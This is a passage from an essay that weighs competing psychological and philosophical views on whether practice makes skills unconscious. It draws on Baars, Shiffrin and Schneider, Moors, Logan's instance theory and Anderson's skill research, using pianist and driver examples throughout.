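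Chronic pain is the most difficult case, since it never permanently fades. Baars had already made an exception for pain when he claimed that repeated stimuli fade however intense they are. He explained this by saying that an event can remain informative because it matters to a person's goals. There is some evidence that goals affect fading. A hungry animal keeps showing an orienting response to a sound that signals food for many repetitions, but soon stops once it has eaten. The sound gives the hungry animal information it can use, whereas a pain that has been the same for years, and that the sufferer can do nothing about, may not reduce any uncertainty. It seems more natural to say that pain stays conscious because it is important, whether or not it is informative.

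### Measuring informativeness separately from awareness

The replies about chairs and pain share a weakness. If the only evidence that an event is still informative is that people are still conscious of it, no result could disprove the theory. Baars needed a measure of informativeness that did not depend on whether people were conscious of the event.

In simple cases, an experimenter can use information theory to fix the number of possible signals and the probability of each, then calculate the information in bits before anyone takes part. In the early 1950s, W. E. Hick and Ray Hyman used this method to show that the time people take to choose between alternatives depends on how much information the choice involves. In Sokolov's experiments, the experimenter also decides in advance when to change or omit a sound.

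The amount of information is harder to calculate for a skill, because it depends on which possibilities the experimenter counts. In the search task, the presence or absence of a target carries one bit on every trial, and practice does not reduce it. But under consistent mapping, a person soon learns that digits are always targets, and that fact then carries no information. The practised task can therefore count as equally informative as before or as hardly informative at all. Baars could say that people remain conscious of what is uncertain and lose awareness of what is settled. This claim is testable only if the experimenter decides which parts of the task are uncertain and which are settled before collecting any reports.

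In Pani's experiment, the image of a memorised shape returned to consciousness when the choice became harder, even though the shape was just as familiar and predictable as before. Only the answer had become less certain. Baars grouped novelty, informativeness and difficulty together to explain the result, but a difficult task also demands more effort and closer attention, and either might have brought the image back.

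Baars said he was using the concept of information qualitatively and would not try to quantify it. He thought it could be measured only for small, experimentally defined parts of the evidence. He proposed giving people material with a known information content and measuring how long they had to be conscious of it to learn it. He expected the time to rise with the amount of information. Experimenters could test his account of practice in the same way by varying how predictable each step of a skill is, keeping its difficulty constant, and asking people about their awareness throughout.

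### Habituation and skill

Much of the evidence for the redundancy effects concerns habituation, in which people stop responding to a constant or repeated stimulus. This evidence applies to skills only if automatizing a skill is the same kind of change. Baars usually listed the two side by side, but near the end of his chapter he wrote that they seem so similar that "it is intriguing to wonder about a connection". He hypothesized that brief images of goals, such as a pianist's idea of the next chord, may guide skilled actions, and that a skill may become automatic when people habituate to these images. Pani's fading image would then link the two phenomena.

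Both depend on predictability as well as repetition. Baars compared the failure of varied practice to the way people stay conscious of a stimulus that keeps changing.

In other respects, habituation and skill learning look like opposites. An animal that has habituated to a sound responds to it less, while a person who has practised a search responds more to its targets. In Shiffrin and Schneider's experiment, practised digits drew attention even when people were trying to ignore them. The stimulus also stays the same in habituation, whereas a skilled driver or reader deals with new roads and new sentences. In a skill, the relation between situations and responses repeats. People may lose awareness of how they apply this relation, but not necessarily in the way they stop hearing a steady noise.

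The hypothesis about goal images could connect fading smells and stabilised images to skills, but Baars presented it as something to investigate and had no direct evidence for it. Without a proven link, they add little to the case about skills, which then depends mainly on everyday examples such as driving and on Pani's 18 trials.

### Broadcasts too brief to report

Baars also left some doubt about whether a practised content leaves the workspace at all, because of a puzzle in his theory. A content needs support from many processors to enter the workspace, but it cannot recruit them until it has been there. One solution he considered, the momentary access hypothesis, was that every competing content gets a very short broadcast. If enough processors respond, the broadcast continues until the person can report the content. The hypothesis seemed to fit evidence that a touch on the skin may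 take up to half a second to become conscious, although the brain responds much sooner.

The hypothesis allows two possible outcomes of practice, and Baars did not choose between them. Once an event is predictable, a direct unconscious connection may take over from the workspace. Alternatively, the broadcasts may continue but become shorter until people find them very difficult to report.

The pianist cannot say which finger played the high note. If a direct connection has replaced the broadcast, practice has taken the movement out of consciousness, as the first view holds. If the broadcast has only become shorter, she may be conscious of each finger for an instant but unable to report it later. Baars considered a similar question when he discussed stimuli too weak or brief to report. He compared very short broadcasts to the letters in Sperling's experiment, which people saw but could not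 name afterwards, and thought the methods of the time might not be able to settle it.

Baars's later writings kept the general idea but gave it less prominence. In *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, Baars (1997) listed informativeness in a footnote as one of at least five further conditions that a full account of consciousness seems to require. He still argued that more novel situations need more conscious involvement, and that habitual responses work well in predictable ones. He suggested, for example, that health campaigns connecting lighting a cigarette with its long-term dangers may make smokers more conscious of a largely automatic habit, and so give them more chances to change it. In the preface to the 2011 edition of his earlier book, Baars complained that many discussions of his theory dealt with global broadcasting and ignored the other conditions.

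Later descriptions also tended to treat the change in consciousness as a matter of degree. In 1988, Baars sometimes wrote that drivers minimise their consciousness of the controls, but he summarised his chapter by saying that once people have adapted, repeating the same input produces no conscious experience. Franklin, Baars and colleagues (2005), in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, wrote that predictable skills become "more automatic, that is, less conscious" with practice, and that their details tend to return to consciousness when the skill repeatedly fails. This makes reduced consciousness part of the definition of "automatic". Shiffrin and Schneider defined the term by attention and control, so their evidence that a process is automatic cannot by itself show that people are less conscious of it.

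By 2002 Baars was also citing brain imaging to support his view. Baars (2013), in *A scientific approach to silent consciousness*, applied the idea to meditation, in which people may repeat a syllable or a movement thousands of times. He described heavily practised tasks as "minimally conscious" and concluded that repetition may make redundant elements fade. This fits Pani's gradual decline better than a complete loss would. It is also weaker than the claim that practice removes a skill from consciousness, because a pianist who is minimally conscious of her fingers is still conscious of them.

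## Second view: practice changes attention and control, not consciousness

Shiffrin and Schneider wrote only a few sentences about consciousness in 1977 and did not use it to define either mode of processing. In their theory, memory is a large network of nodes, each holding some information, and most nodes are inactive at any moment. The active ones make up the short-term store. Shiffrin and Schneider suggested that the "phenomenological feeling of consciousness" may lie in part of this store, particularly the part a person is attending to and using in a controlled process.

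Taken alone, the suggestion would support Baars. If consciousness lies where attention is, a skill that practice has freed from attention should also leave consciousness. But the rest of the theory allows controlled processes that people cannot observe and automatic ones that they notice. It is therefore compatible with the more cautious view that changes in attention and control do not show what the pianist experiences. A bolder version of this view, that her experience has stayed the same, needs its own evidence.

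### Accessible and veiled processes

Shiffrin and Schneider divided control processes into accessible and veiled ones. Accessible processes are slow enough for people to notice, and people can start or change them on instruction. Examples are repeating a list silently and searching memory by going through the alphabet. Veiled processes are too fast to observe and hard to change by instruction. The main example is comparing remembered letters with displayed ones under varied mapping. A person searching this way knows which letters to look for and whether one has appeared, but has little sense of the comparisons in between. These comparisons still count as controlled because they need attention, are limited in rate and don't require long training.

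People usually don't notice the parts of an automatic process either, because it runs quickly and without attention. When a driver brakes at a red light, for example, the sight of the light may activate several nodes in turn. Each enters the short-term store, but if none attracts attention, they may all fade within a few hundred milliseconds, and the driver may never know that the sequence occurred. Shiffrin and Schneider allowed for exceptions when a person directs attention to the process while it is running, or when the process includes a response that draws attention. The letters that seemed to jump out after training had acquired such a response, so an automatic process made people notice them.

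The theory could also explain why skilled people can report so little about what they do. Shiffrin and Schneider assumed that people store in long-term memory what they attend to and process in a controlled way. A pianist who is not attending to her fingers would therefore remember little about them a minute later, whatever she felt as she played.

### Testing the features of automaticity one at a time

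This argument treats attention, control and awareness as separate properties. In 1994, the psychologist John Bargh divided automaticity into four features (awareness, intention, efficiency and control) and argued that most everyday processes are automatic in some of these respects but not in others. Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer went further in 2006. They defined each feature without reference to the others, so that researchers could test them one at a time. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, restated the main definitions and reviewed the evidence on whether the features go together. For the pianist, they lead to five different questions:

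| Feature | When a process has it | Question about the pianist |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | No goal of performing the process causes it | Do her hands start a familiar piece when she meant to play another? |
| Uncontrolled | A goal of stopping or changing it does not succeed | Can she stop at once when someone asks? |
| Efficient | It needs little attentional capacity | How much does her conversation suffer while she plays? |
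| Fast | It takes little time | How soon after one note can she play the next? |
| Unconscious | The person is not conscious of its input, its output or the transition between them | Does she feel the keys, hear the notes and notice how she chooses her fingers? |

Moors treats the features as conditions under which a process can occur rather than fixed properties of it. A pianist may play the same piece well during a conversation but badly while doing mental arithmetic. Researchers have also emphasised different features, with Posner and Snyder stressing the lack of control in 1975 and Shiffrin stressing efficiency by 1988. Moors therefore advises anyone who calls a process automatic to specify which features they mean.

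Her definition of an unconscious process is very broad, because a person need only be unaware of one of its three elements. By this definition, the letter comparisons are unconscious even though the person sees the letters and knows the answer. Much of what beginners do is also unconscious. Anyone who claims that practice makes a skill unconscious therefore has to say which element the person stops being aware of. Pani, for example, asked people about the image they were using, not about how they compared it with the shapes in front of them.

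Moors argues that the features of automatic processing do not always go together. If so, evidence that a skill has become efficient does not show that it has become unconscious. A single exception can disprove the claim that one feature requires another. Some exceptions concern control. Van Gaal and colleagues gave people a signal to withhold a response, and it slowed or stopped their responses even though they did not consciously see it. Other exceptions concern attention. Jiang and colleagues showed people pictures of nude men and women that they could not consciously see. The pictures drew attention according to the viewer's sexual preference, and people then responded faster to targets that followed a picture of the preferred sex.

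In these experiments, people attended to something or acted on it without being aware of it. The bolder version of the second view requires that people can be aware of something while giving it little or no attention, and the evidence for this is weaker.

### Awareness with little attention

Many experiments seem to show that awareness requires attention. People absorbed in one task often fail to notice an unexpected object in plain sight, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. They may also miss an item that appears about 200 milliseconds after one they were attending to. A pianist absorbed in conversation could be unaware of her fingers for the same reason.

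Jeremy Wolfe objected in 1999 that people may see the unexpected object and immediately forget it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied that people who forget what they saw, like the participants in Sperling's experiment, still say that they saw something, whereas people in studies of inattentional blindness say that they saw nothing. His reply is reasonable for unexpected objects but weaker for skills. A pianist who cannot say which finger she used may still say that she felt the keys, much as Sperling's participants said that they saw something.

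Prinz and Felipe De Brigard hold that all consciousness requires attention. Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya think that people need deliberate attention to become conscious of unfamiliar or unexpected things, but not of familiar things or the gist of a scene. On their view, people would not need deliberate attention to be conscious of a practised skill, because practice makes things familiar. But critics of the experiments on gist argue that people were probably paying some attention to the supposedly unattended scenes. Given Block's distinction, access might require attention even if experience does not. Philosophers still disagree about whether attention is necessary for consciousness, sufficient for it, both or neither, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

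In 2015 the philosopher Carolyn Dicey Jennings argued that the evidence about gist, mental imagery and phenomenal consciousness did not settle whether consciousness can occur without attention. She proposed a stronger candidate, conscious entrainment, which accompanies skilled behaviour and sometimes occurs without attention. An example might be a pianist so absorbed in a piece that she no longer directs her own playing, although she experiences it vividly. If attention is absent in such cases, a skill can remain conscious after it has stopped needing attention.

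Whether attention is absent depends on how it is defined. The absorbed pianist makes no effort to concentrate, but she may well fail to hear the traffic outside, so her mind is still giving the music priority. She is attending closely if attention is any selection of one content over others, but she may not be attending at all if she has to direct the selection herself. Moors distinguishes the amount of attention from its direction, and practice could reduce the amount that playing requires without changing its direction. Jennings's pianist has her mind on the music, while a pianist who talks as she plays has hers on the conversation, so the vivid experience of the first is poor evidence about the second.

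### Repetition in place of attention

Moors describes how attention could fall without awareness falling. In her model, the quality of a mental representation depends on how strong, lasting and distinct it is. The representation has to reach one threshold of quality to be processed at all and a higher one to become conscious. Attention raises the quality, but so do repetition and a stronger or longer stimulus, and a gain in one can make up for a loss in another.

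Several experiments fit this model. Bruchmann and colleagues found that people could be conscious of an unattended stimulus if it lasted long enough, and could remain unconscious of an attended one if it was brief and masked. Reynolds and colleagues found that an unattended stimulus needed 50% more contrast than an attended one. Risko and colleagues found that inattention to a word's location mattered less if the word had appeared before. Practice might similarly strengthen the feel of a familiar chord until the pianist could be conscious of it with very little attention.

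Baars predicted the opposite, and his redundancy effects are a problem for this use of the model. If repetition only strengthened a representation, people should become more conscious of a steady smell. Moors cites Ling and Carrasco's suggestion that sustained attention first strengthens a representation and then weakens it through adaptation, which might explain some fading. The experiment with repeated words is also limited evidence, since it concerned how people process a stimulus, not whether they are aware of the steps in a skill. The model explains how a practised skill could stay conscious with less attention, but nobody has yet used it to show that this happens.

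### Baars on attention and "strategic control"

Baars also distinguished attention from consciousness. He observed that people ask each other to pay attention but not to be conscious, and that looking and listening are more active than seeing and hearing. He defined attention as the control of access to consciousness. This control can be voluntary, as when someone decides to watch the television news, or automatic, as when a person hears their own name in a conversation they were ignoring.

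Baars wrote that when people practise voluntarily attending to an event until their attention becomes automatic, they are more likely to become conscious of the event, as with trained search targets. Drivers, for example, practise attending to the colour of a traffic light much more than to the paint on its pole. An experienced driver may notice the light without deciding to look for it and still see it clearly, so voluntary attention has fallen without reducing awareness of the light. Baars agrees with the second view on this point, but not about the details of the driver's own response, such as the pressure of the foot on the pedal.

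Baars was less happy with the vocabulary of the 1977 papers. He regarded "attention", "verbal report" and "strategic control" as scientific euphemisms that often hide questions about consciousness. He accepted that "strategic control" was a good term for describing how people lose voluntary control over automatic skills, but he thought using it avoided the question of how voluntary control is connected with conscious experience. He proposed that a voluntary act starts with a brief conscious image of its goal, after which unconscious processors carry out the details.

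The complaint is partly fair, since Shiffrin and Schneider had much evidence about control and only a tentative suggestion about experience. But a neutral term is useful while the connection between control and consciousness is in dispute. If they had called controlled search "conscious search", they would have assumed part of Baars's conclusion, and their veiled controlled processes would have sounded like a contradiction. Franklin and colleagues later used "focal attention", "awareness" and "strategic processing" as names for conscious cognition. That makes it hard to say that a person's attention to a skill has fallen while their awareness of it has stayed the same.

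Baars took interference between tasks as evidence of the limited capacity that underlies consciousness, but he conceded that some events use this capacity even though people do not report them as conscious. So a practised skill that interferes less with conversation is using less capacity, but it has not necessarily become less conscious.

### Measuring attention and awareness together

An experiment could separate the two views by measuring attention and awareness at several stages of practice. Experimenters could estimate how much attention a piano piece needs by measuring how much playing it disrupts a second task. To measure awareness, they could interrupt the pianist at unpredictable moments and ask which finger she has just used and how clearly she felt it. If the disruption shrank over several weeks while her answers stayed accurate and her ratings stayed high, the piece would need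 less attention without a matching loss of awareness. If her accuracy and ratings fell too, that would favour Baars's view, although she might still be forgetting each movement before she could report it.

The questions could change what they are supposed to measure. An interruption just after a note, like Sperling's signal after the letters had gone, might lead the pianist to attend to a sensation that would otherwise have faded unnoticed. Keeping interruptions rare would make her less likely to watch her fingers in advance, but would not remove this problem.

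She might also work out the answer from habit, without having felt anything. To prevent this, the experimenter could teach her two fingerings for the same passage and have her switch between them. But which finger she used would then be less predictable, and Baars expects unpredictable details to stay conscious. Switching might also stop the passage from becoming automatic, as varied mapping did in the search experiments. The experimenter would therefore have to include passages with a fixed fingering and check that both kinds disrupt the second task only slightly and to the same degree. If her ratings fell only for the fixed passages, predictability would be the likely reason. If they stayed high for both, that would support the bolder version of the second view.

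Even this result would not prove that attention is separate from consciousness. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Eric Schwitzgebel points out that two things can vary separately even when one is part of the other. People of the same height can have bones of different lengths, but a researcher studying the effects of height should not control for bone length, because it is part of height. Schwitzgebel was discussing signal strength, but the same question arises about attention. If attention is part of consciousness, a pianist who needs less attention to play may be less conscious of her playing in one respect, even if she can still say which finger she used.

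## Third view: practice replaces the old process with a different one

Children first add small numbers by counting up one at a time. Later they remember that 6 and 7 make 13, and stop counting. A ten-year-old who gives the answer at once can't describe any counting behind it, because there was none. In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, the psychologist Gordon Logan (1988) took this as a model of how people become automatic at many tasks. On this view, a practised person reaches the same result as a beginner by a different process, and the beginner's steps no longer happen at all, even unconsciously or without attention.

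### Three stages of learning a skill

In 1967, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided skill learning into three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what the task requires, often from instructions, and go through it step by step. In the associative stage, they get rid of errors and link the right actions more firmly to the situations that require them. In the autonomous stage, the skill becomes faster, needs less attention and is less easily disrupted by distraction. A learner driver first has to recall which pedal is which, later stops stalling the engine, and eventually changes gear while talking to a passenger.

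The stages describe how performance changes but do not explain why. A single process that kept getting faster might produce much the same changes. Logan and the psychologist John Anderson both proposed mechanisms by which practice changes the process itself, but they disagreed about what replaces the old one.

### Building facts into rules

Anderson's theory, which he developed from the early 1980s, separates two kinds of knowledge. Declarative knowledge consists of facts a person can look up in memory and usually state. Procedural knowledge consists of rules, called productions, which specify what to do when a condition matches something in working memory, the small amount of information a person is currently holding and using. Beginners have facts about a new task but no rules specific to it, so they use very general rules, such as one for copying the solution to a similar problem.

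Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, followed a student called BR who was learning the programming language LISP. After about five hours of practice with existing functions, she had to define a new one, FIRST, that would return the first item in a list. LISP already had a function that did this, called CAR, so her only problem was how to write a definition. She had a general template and one example, which converts Fahrenheit to Celsius:

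`(DEFUN F-TO-C (TEMP) (QUOTIENT (DIFFERENCE TEMP 32) 1.8))`

The answer she needed was much shorter:

`(DEFUN FIRST (LIST1) (CAR LIST1))`

DEFUN marks a definition, FIRST is the function's name, and LIST1 stands for whatever list the user supplies. BR copied DEFUN from the template and added the name. The next item in the template was "parameters", a word she did not understand. She looked at the example, saw a variable in brackets after the name, and wrote (LIST1). She didn't understand "process description" either, but she inferred from the example that it meant the calculation, so she wrote CAR.

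Next BR had to specify what CAR should work on. In the example, the expression after QUOTIENT is in brackets because it is itself a calculation. BR copied the brackets too and wrote (CAR (LIST1)). LISP treated LIST1 as a function name and returned an error message. She put a quotation mark in front of the brackets, and the function then returned the word LIST1 instead of the first item in the list. After some more work she removed the brackets.

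Anderson and his colleagues had written a computer simulation that reproduced her main steps. After solving the problem, the simulation formed two new rules by a process Anderson calls knowledge compilation, which has two parts. Proceduralization builds facts into a rule, so the person no longer has to consult them. Composition merges consecutive rules into a single rule with the same effect.

The first new rule applies when the goal is to define a function of one variable. It writes DEFUN, the name and the variable in the right order, and then sets the goal of coding the calculation. The layout that BR had to read from a template is now part of the rule, and one step does the work of several. The second rule applies when a function has to work on one of the definition's own variables. It simply writes the variable's name, which settles the question of the brackets. With these rules, someone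 who defines another function needs less in working memory:

| Content | In working memory for FIRST? | In working memory next time? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of defining a function | Yes | Yes |
| What the function has to calculate | Yes | Yes |
| The name of the variable | Yes | Yes |
| The template | Yes | No |
| The temperature example | Yes | No |
| A separate goal for each part of the template | Yes | No |
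| Whether the variable needs brackets | Yes | No |

BR could presumably have talked about any of these while she was defining FIRST. According to the theory, the last four play no part the next time, even unconsciously, because none of the new rules refers to them. The theory does not equate working memory with consciousness. That link requires a further assumption, that people are conscious of roughly what they hold in working memory, which is plausible because they can usually report it.

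Students who used Anderson's teaching program defined FIRST and then a more complex function, SECOND. The median number of errors in the layout of the definition fell from 2 to 0, and the time to type it fell from 237 seconds to 96. For the variable that the function works on, errors fell from 3 to 0 and the time from 96 seconds to 26. Compilation could explain such rapid learning, but a student who remembered the finished definition of FIRST had a much better example to copy for SECOND, and might have improved as much without forming a new rule.

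Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) tested the idea more directly in *The Role of Examples and Rules*. People memorised eight examples, each illustrating a different rule, and practised applying the rules to new cases for four or five days. Every rule worked in both directions, but people gradually became better at using it in the direction they had practised than in the other. Someone who consults a fact should be able to use it in either direction, whereas a production runs only from its condition to its action, so the growing difference suggests that people had stopped consulting the fact. However, stored answers to the practised cases, which are the basis of Logan's theory, might also have favoured one direction.

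### A race between calculating and remembering

Logan assumed that each time people attend to an item and respond to it, they store a separate memory, which he called an instance. It includes the person's goal, the item, how they interpreted it and what they did. Attending to the same item again retrieves these memories, whether or not the person wants them. A beginner has none and has to use an algorithm, a general method such as counting that gives the right answer slowly. On later trials with that item, the algorithm and the retrieval of every stored memory start at the same time, and the person can respond as soon as the first one finishes. Logan calls performance automatic when the answer comes from memory.

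In the simplest version of the theory, practice speeds up neither the algorithm nor the retrieval of any single memory. People improve because the fastest of many retrievals tends to be faster than the fastest of a few. Logan worked out how much faster by assuming that retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution, which can have the lopsided shape typical of reaction times, with a long tail of slow ones. The probability that one retrieval has finished by time t is then

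F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/a)^c]

where a sets the time scale and c sets the shape. The probability that it is still running is exp[−(t/a)^c]. If there are n memories and their retrieval times are independent, the probability that all of them are still running is this quantity raised to the power n:

exp[−n(t/a)^c] = exp[−(n^(1/c) · t/a)^c]

The right-hand side has the same form as before, except that n^(−1/c) now multiplies the time scale a. The fastest retrieval therefore follows the same distribution on a shorter scale, and its mean shrinks in proportion:

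expected fastest of n retrievals = n^(−1/c) × expected time of one retrieval

If c is 2, four memories cut the expected time to a half, 25 to a fifth and 100 to a tenth. If a single retrieval takes 2 seconds on average, the first 100 memories reduce the time to 0.2 seconds, but another 300 reduce it only to 0.1. Psychologists call this pattern of large early gains and small later ones the power law of practice, and have observed it in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. Actual response times level off well above zero because people still have to see the item and press a key.

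Other theories predict the power law too, but Logan's also predicts that the standard deviation of the times will shrink by the same factor as the mean, since the whole distribution contracts. Logan showed that the result does not depend on assuming a Weibull distribution, because the minimum of many independent samples from any distribution of positive times approaches a Weibull as the number of samples grows.

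The algorithm soon loses most races to memory retrieval. If it takes as long as a single retrieval on average, and both times follow an exponential distribution (a Weibull with c equal to 1), it wins with probability 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of stored memories. With nine memories, it wins one race in ten. In Logan's simulations, which used a range of faster and slower algorithms, the algorithm won an average of 21% of races by the 16th presentation of an item and 16% by the 32nd.

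In these simulations, the difference in response time between the slowest and the fastest algorithms fell from 97 milliseconds at the first presentation to 15 milliseconds at the 32nd. This offers another explanation for the flat search functions in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments. People who compare characters one by one take longer when there are more of them, but the number matters less as they come to remember the answers instead. Logan thought this explanation worked well for comparing one character with a list in memory. He was less sure about searching a display, where he accepted that trained targets may also attract attention.

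### Alphabet arithmetic

Logan tested the theory by asking adults to judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true, a task they find as laborious as children find addition. Most said they counted through the alphabet, which fits the 400 to 500 milliseconds that each extra step added to their response times. Participants trained on ten letters from one half of the alphabet, adding 2, 3, 4 or 5, and saw each of 80 equations 72 times over 12 sessions.

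As the theory predicted, the means and standard deviations of their times both fell roughly as power functions with the same exponent. By the end of training, the number of steps in an equation made almost no difference. In a further session, people worked with the other half of the alphabet. They became much slower, and each step again added about 400 milliseconds.

If people had learned to count faster, or to count without noticing, the skill should have helped them with the new letters. It evidently did not, so they must have been remembering the answers to particular equations. Composition did not seem to explain the change either. Logan pointed out that people had not progressed to counting in twos and then in fours, as they might have done if they were merging successive steps.

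Equations that added 5 did not fit the simple theory. After about 24 presentations, people suddenly started to improve faster on them. Several said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. Logan had done the same when he tried the task, remembering E + 5 = J by the initials of the psychologist E. J. Gibson. The change from calculating to remembering can therefore involve a conscious decision, which is missing from a model where independent processes race.

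Logan's theory also suggests why people benefit so little from varied practice. They may remember every trial, but the remembered responses conflict, so the memories are of little use. To test this, Logan had some people alternate between deciding whether a string of letters was a word and deciding whether they could pronounce it. Their word decisions sped up less with repetition than those of people who always made the same decision. Yet they were just as accurate when Logan later asked how often each string had appeared, so they had apparently stored the encounters without being able to use them.

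The theory less easily explains how practice transfers to new items. Schneider and Fisk, for example, found that people trained to detect some words from a category were also quick to detect other words from it. Logan suggested that someone who decides that a trout is a fish may store the event as another encounter with "fish". That may be true, but it lets almost anything count as an instance, which makes the theory harder to test. Logan accepted that people probably learn general procedures as well.

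### Counting dots and imagining responses

Lassaline and Logan found similar results with random patterns of six to eleven dots. At first, people took longer to answer when there were more dots. With practice, they recognised the patterns and answered as quickly for eleven dots as for six.

Speelman and Shadbolt (2018), in *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, asked whether people would make this change sooner if they knew that the patterns repeated. They told 17 people in advance and left another 17 to find out for themselves. Everyone saw six patterns 90 times each. Between the first and third of five phases of practice, the extra time per dot fell from 230 milliseconds to 66. The informed group was somewhat faster on average, but the difference was not significant, and a Bayesian analysis found almost equal support for a difference and for no difference.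 The evidence on the rate of improvement was clearer, favouring a model in which both groups improved at the same rate by about 12 to 1. Knowing about the repetition apparently did not help people automatize the task faster.

Afterwards, Speelman and Shadbolt asked people when the repetition had begun to help them. Their answers did not correlate with when their response times suggested they had stopped counting. People may have changed methods without noticing, or they may have noticed but been unable to say when it happened in a session of more than 500 trials. Either way, people's own accounts are a poor guide to when one process has replaced another.

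A newer experiment concerns Logan's assumption that memories come back whether or not people want them. Liefooghe, Jim and De Houwer (2021), in *Automatic effects of covert practice*, had people press a left or right key to sort pictures by one rule, such as whether an object was mechanical, and then sort the same pictures by another, such as size. They averaged 932 milliseconds when a picture now required the opposite key and 854 when it required the same one. For pictures they had not practised, the difference was only 5 milliseconds and not significant.

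The effect also appeared in the half of participants who had only imagined pressing the keys during practice. So ten imagined responses to a picture can be enough to create a memory that later intrudes on a different task. People imagine the response deliberately, and presumably consciously, but they later retrieve it without intending to.

### Looking for distinct phases

If people change from one process to another, their times should change abruptly. A smooth average curve does not rule out abrupt changes in individuals. Suppose ten people each switch suddenly from counting to remembering, but at different points in practice. Their average time will fall gradually even though nobody improved gradually. *A shift in task routines during the learning of a motor skill* (2008) reported a related problem. The group's average times went through phases like those of individuals, but the timing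 of the group's phases had little to do with when any particular person went through them.

Researchers had also found it hard to identify when a person stops computing an answer and starts retrieving it, according to *Phases of Learning* (2017), a UCI School of Social Sciences announcement of a talk by Caitlin Tenison. In 2016, Tenison and Anderson studied this change using an arithmetic task in which 8$3, for instance, means adding three numbers that count down from 8 (8 + 7 + 6 = 21). People solved each practised problem 36 times in a brain scanner. For every person and problem, the researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that here used response times to estimate when the person moved between states that can't be observed directly.

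Tenison and Anderson compared models with one to five phases and found that three phases fitted the data best. They proposed that people calculate the answer in the first phase, retrieve it from memory with some effort in the second, and respond directly to the sight of the problem in the third. Brain regions that other research had linked to each of these activities were more active in the corresponding phase. This supports the proposal, although a region can contribute to more than one kind of process.

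The single-phase model represented Logan's theory, in which memories accumulate steadily. But Logan described a transition from an algorithm to memory, and the first two of Tenison and Anderson's phases fit that description well. Their results count more against a single smooth curve than against the idea that people come to remember the answers. The third phase is closer to Anderson's theory, because the answer has become part of a rule. The psychologist Timothy Rickard had proposed a two-phase theory in 1997, in which people choose between calculating and remembering on each trial instead of starting both at once. Researchers including Tenison, Gluck and Anderson later added the phases to a model of how people learn and forget. The combined model described individuals' training more accurately and better predicted performance it had not been fitted to.

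The three phases differ in what someone solving 8$3 could be conscious of. In the first phase, the person has to reach 15 before adding 6. In the second, 21 comes to mind without the person working out 15 first. In the third, the person may type the answer without first recalling it as a fact. Practice therefore removes the step of reaching 15 rather than making it unconscious.

### Why the two skills may not be a matched pair

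Moors defines a process as the transition from an input to an output. When people practise an equation such as A + 2 = C, the question and the answer stay the same, but the transition changes from counting to remembering. The equation therefore suits Baars's contrastive analysis less well than it seems to. Comparing people before and after practice shows how counting differs from remembering, and any difference in consciousness may simply accompany that change of process.

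Logan also explained why automatic processes seem unconscious. An algorithm often has several steps, and people may be able to observe each of them. Retrieval from memory has only one step, so there are no intermediate steps to observe. This is equally true of a beginner who happens to remember an answer. People can seldom say how they recalled the capital of France, even if they learned it yesterday, and nobody concludes that the details of recalling it used to be conscious.

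If the algorithm in the race model starts on every trial, as in Logan's simulations, a practised person may still begin to count and then stop when the answer comes to mind. These fragments of counting could be conscious or unconscious. They would resemble the beginner's first few steps more closely than memory retrieval does, but they would no longer produce the answer. Logan also allowed for people to abandon the algorithm once they trust their memory, in which case the fragments would disappear too.

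Baars acknowledged this kind of worry when he allowed that practised skills might be stored in Anderson's procedural format, and he thought researchers should ideally test every such alternative. Logan's theory creates a bigger problem, because a person who remembers an answer is no longer using the knowledge of how to count, whereas knowledge in a new format might still be the same knowledge.

The objection weakens Baars's use of skills as evidence for his theory more than it weakens the theory itself. Baars also expected a new process to replace the old one, because he held that practice builds specialised processors to take over what the global workspace did at first. People may still need conscious steps when they have neither a stored answer nor a suitable rule. But comparing a skill before and after practice cannot show what consciousness adds to a process that would otherwise be the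 same.

Baars could answer this view with Pani's experiment, because he believed that people were still using the memorised shape after their image of it had faded. Stored answers are a less likely explanation here than in alphabet arithmetic, because the same pair of shapes was unlikely to come up many times in 18 trials. But people could still have switched to a shortcut, such as choosing the rounder shape.

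The test Logan used with the alphabet could help to decide. Once the image had faded, an experimenter could show new pairs of shapes that were no harder than the old ones but differed in other ways, so that a rule about roundness would not work. If people kept choosing quickly and accurately without an image, they would probably still be using a full representation of the shape, and Baars would have his matched pair. If they slowed down and the image came back, they would seem to have been choosing without a full representation.

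The third view also explains some skills better than others. Someone who remembers that A + 2 = C can skip B, but a pianist still has to press every key. Some researchers have extended Logan's theory to bodily movement, and *Motor control for instance* proposes that stored instances guide actions such as moving a hand or placing the feet. Even if the pianist retrieves her fingering this way, her fourth finger still moves and the key still pushes back against it. Practice has replaced the way she worked out which finger to use, which explains why she can't recall working it out. Her inability to say which finger played the high note needs another explanation, because a finger did play it.

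## Fourth view: skilled action stays conscious but is hard to recall or describe

Perhaps the pianist felt her finger play the high note and then forgot. Philosophers usually discuss this possibility with the example of a driver. David Armstrong described how people who have driven a long way without a break can "come to" and realise they had been unaware of what they were doing, even though they had kept the car on the road and perhaps used the brake and the clutch. Futility Closet (2019) quotes his explanation that the driver must have perceived the road, or "the car would be in a ditch", but was not aware of perceiving it.

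The driver may have consciously seen each bend and traffic light but forgotten it within seconds, which would leave the same gap in his memory. The story alone therefore can't show that practised driving is unconscious.

### Forgotten or never experienced

The philosopher Daniel Dennett admitted in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that he had once cherished this case as an example of unconscious perception. He changed his mind because he thought a driver asked at various moments what he had just seen would surely have a few details to report. Dennett came to call the case "rolling consciousness with swift memory loss".

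Yet in 1992 Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that there isn't always a fact about whether someone forgot an experience or never had it. One of their examples was an experiment in which a screen shows a brief flash and then, very soon afterwards, a second stimulus that masks it. People say they saw only the second, but if they have to guess whether there were two, they do much better than chance. Perhaps the first flash influenced their guesses without becoming conscious, or perhaps they saw it and the second stimulus wiped out the memory.

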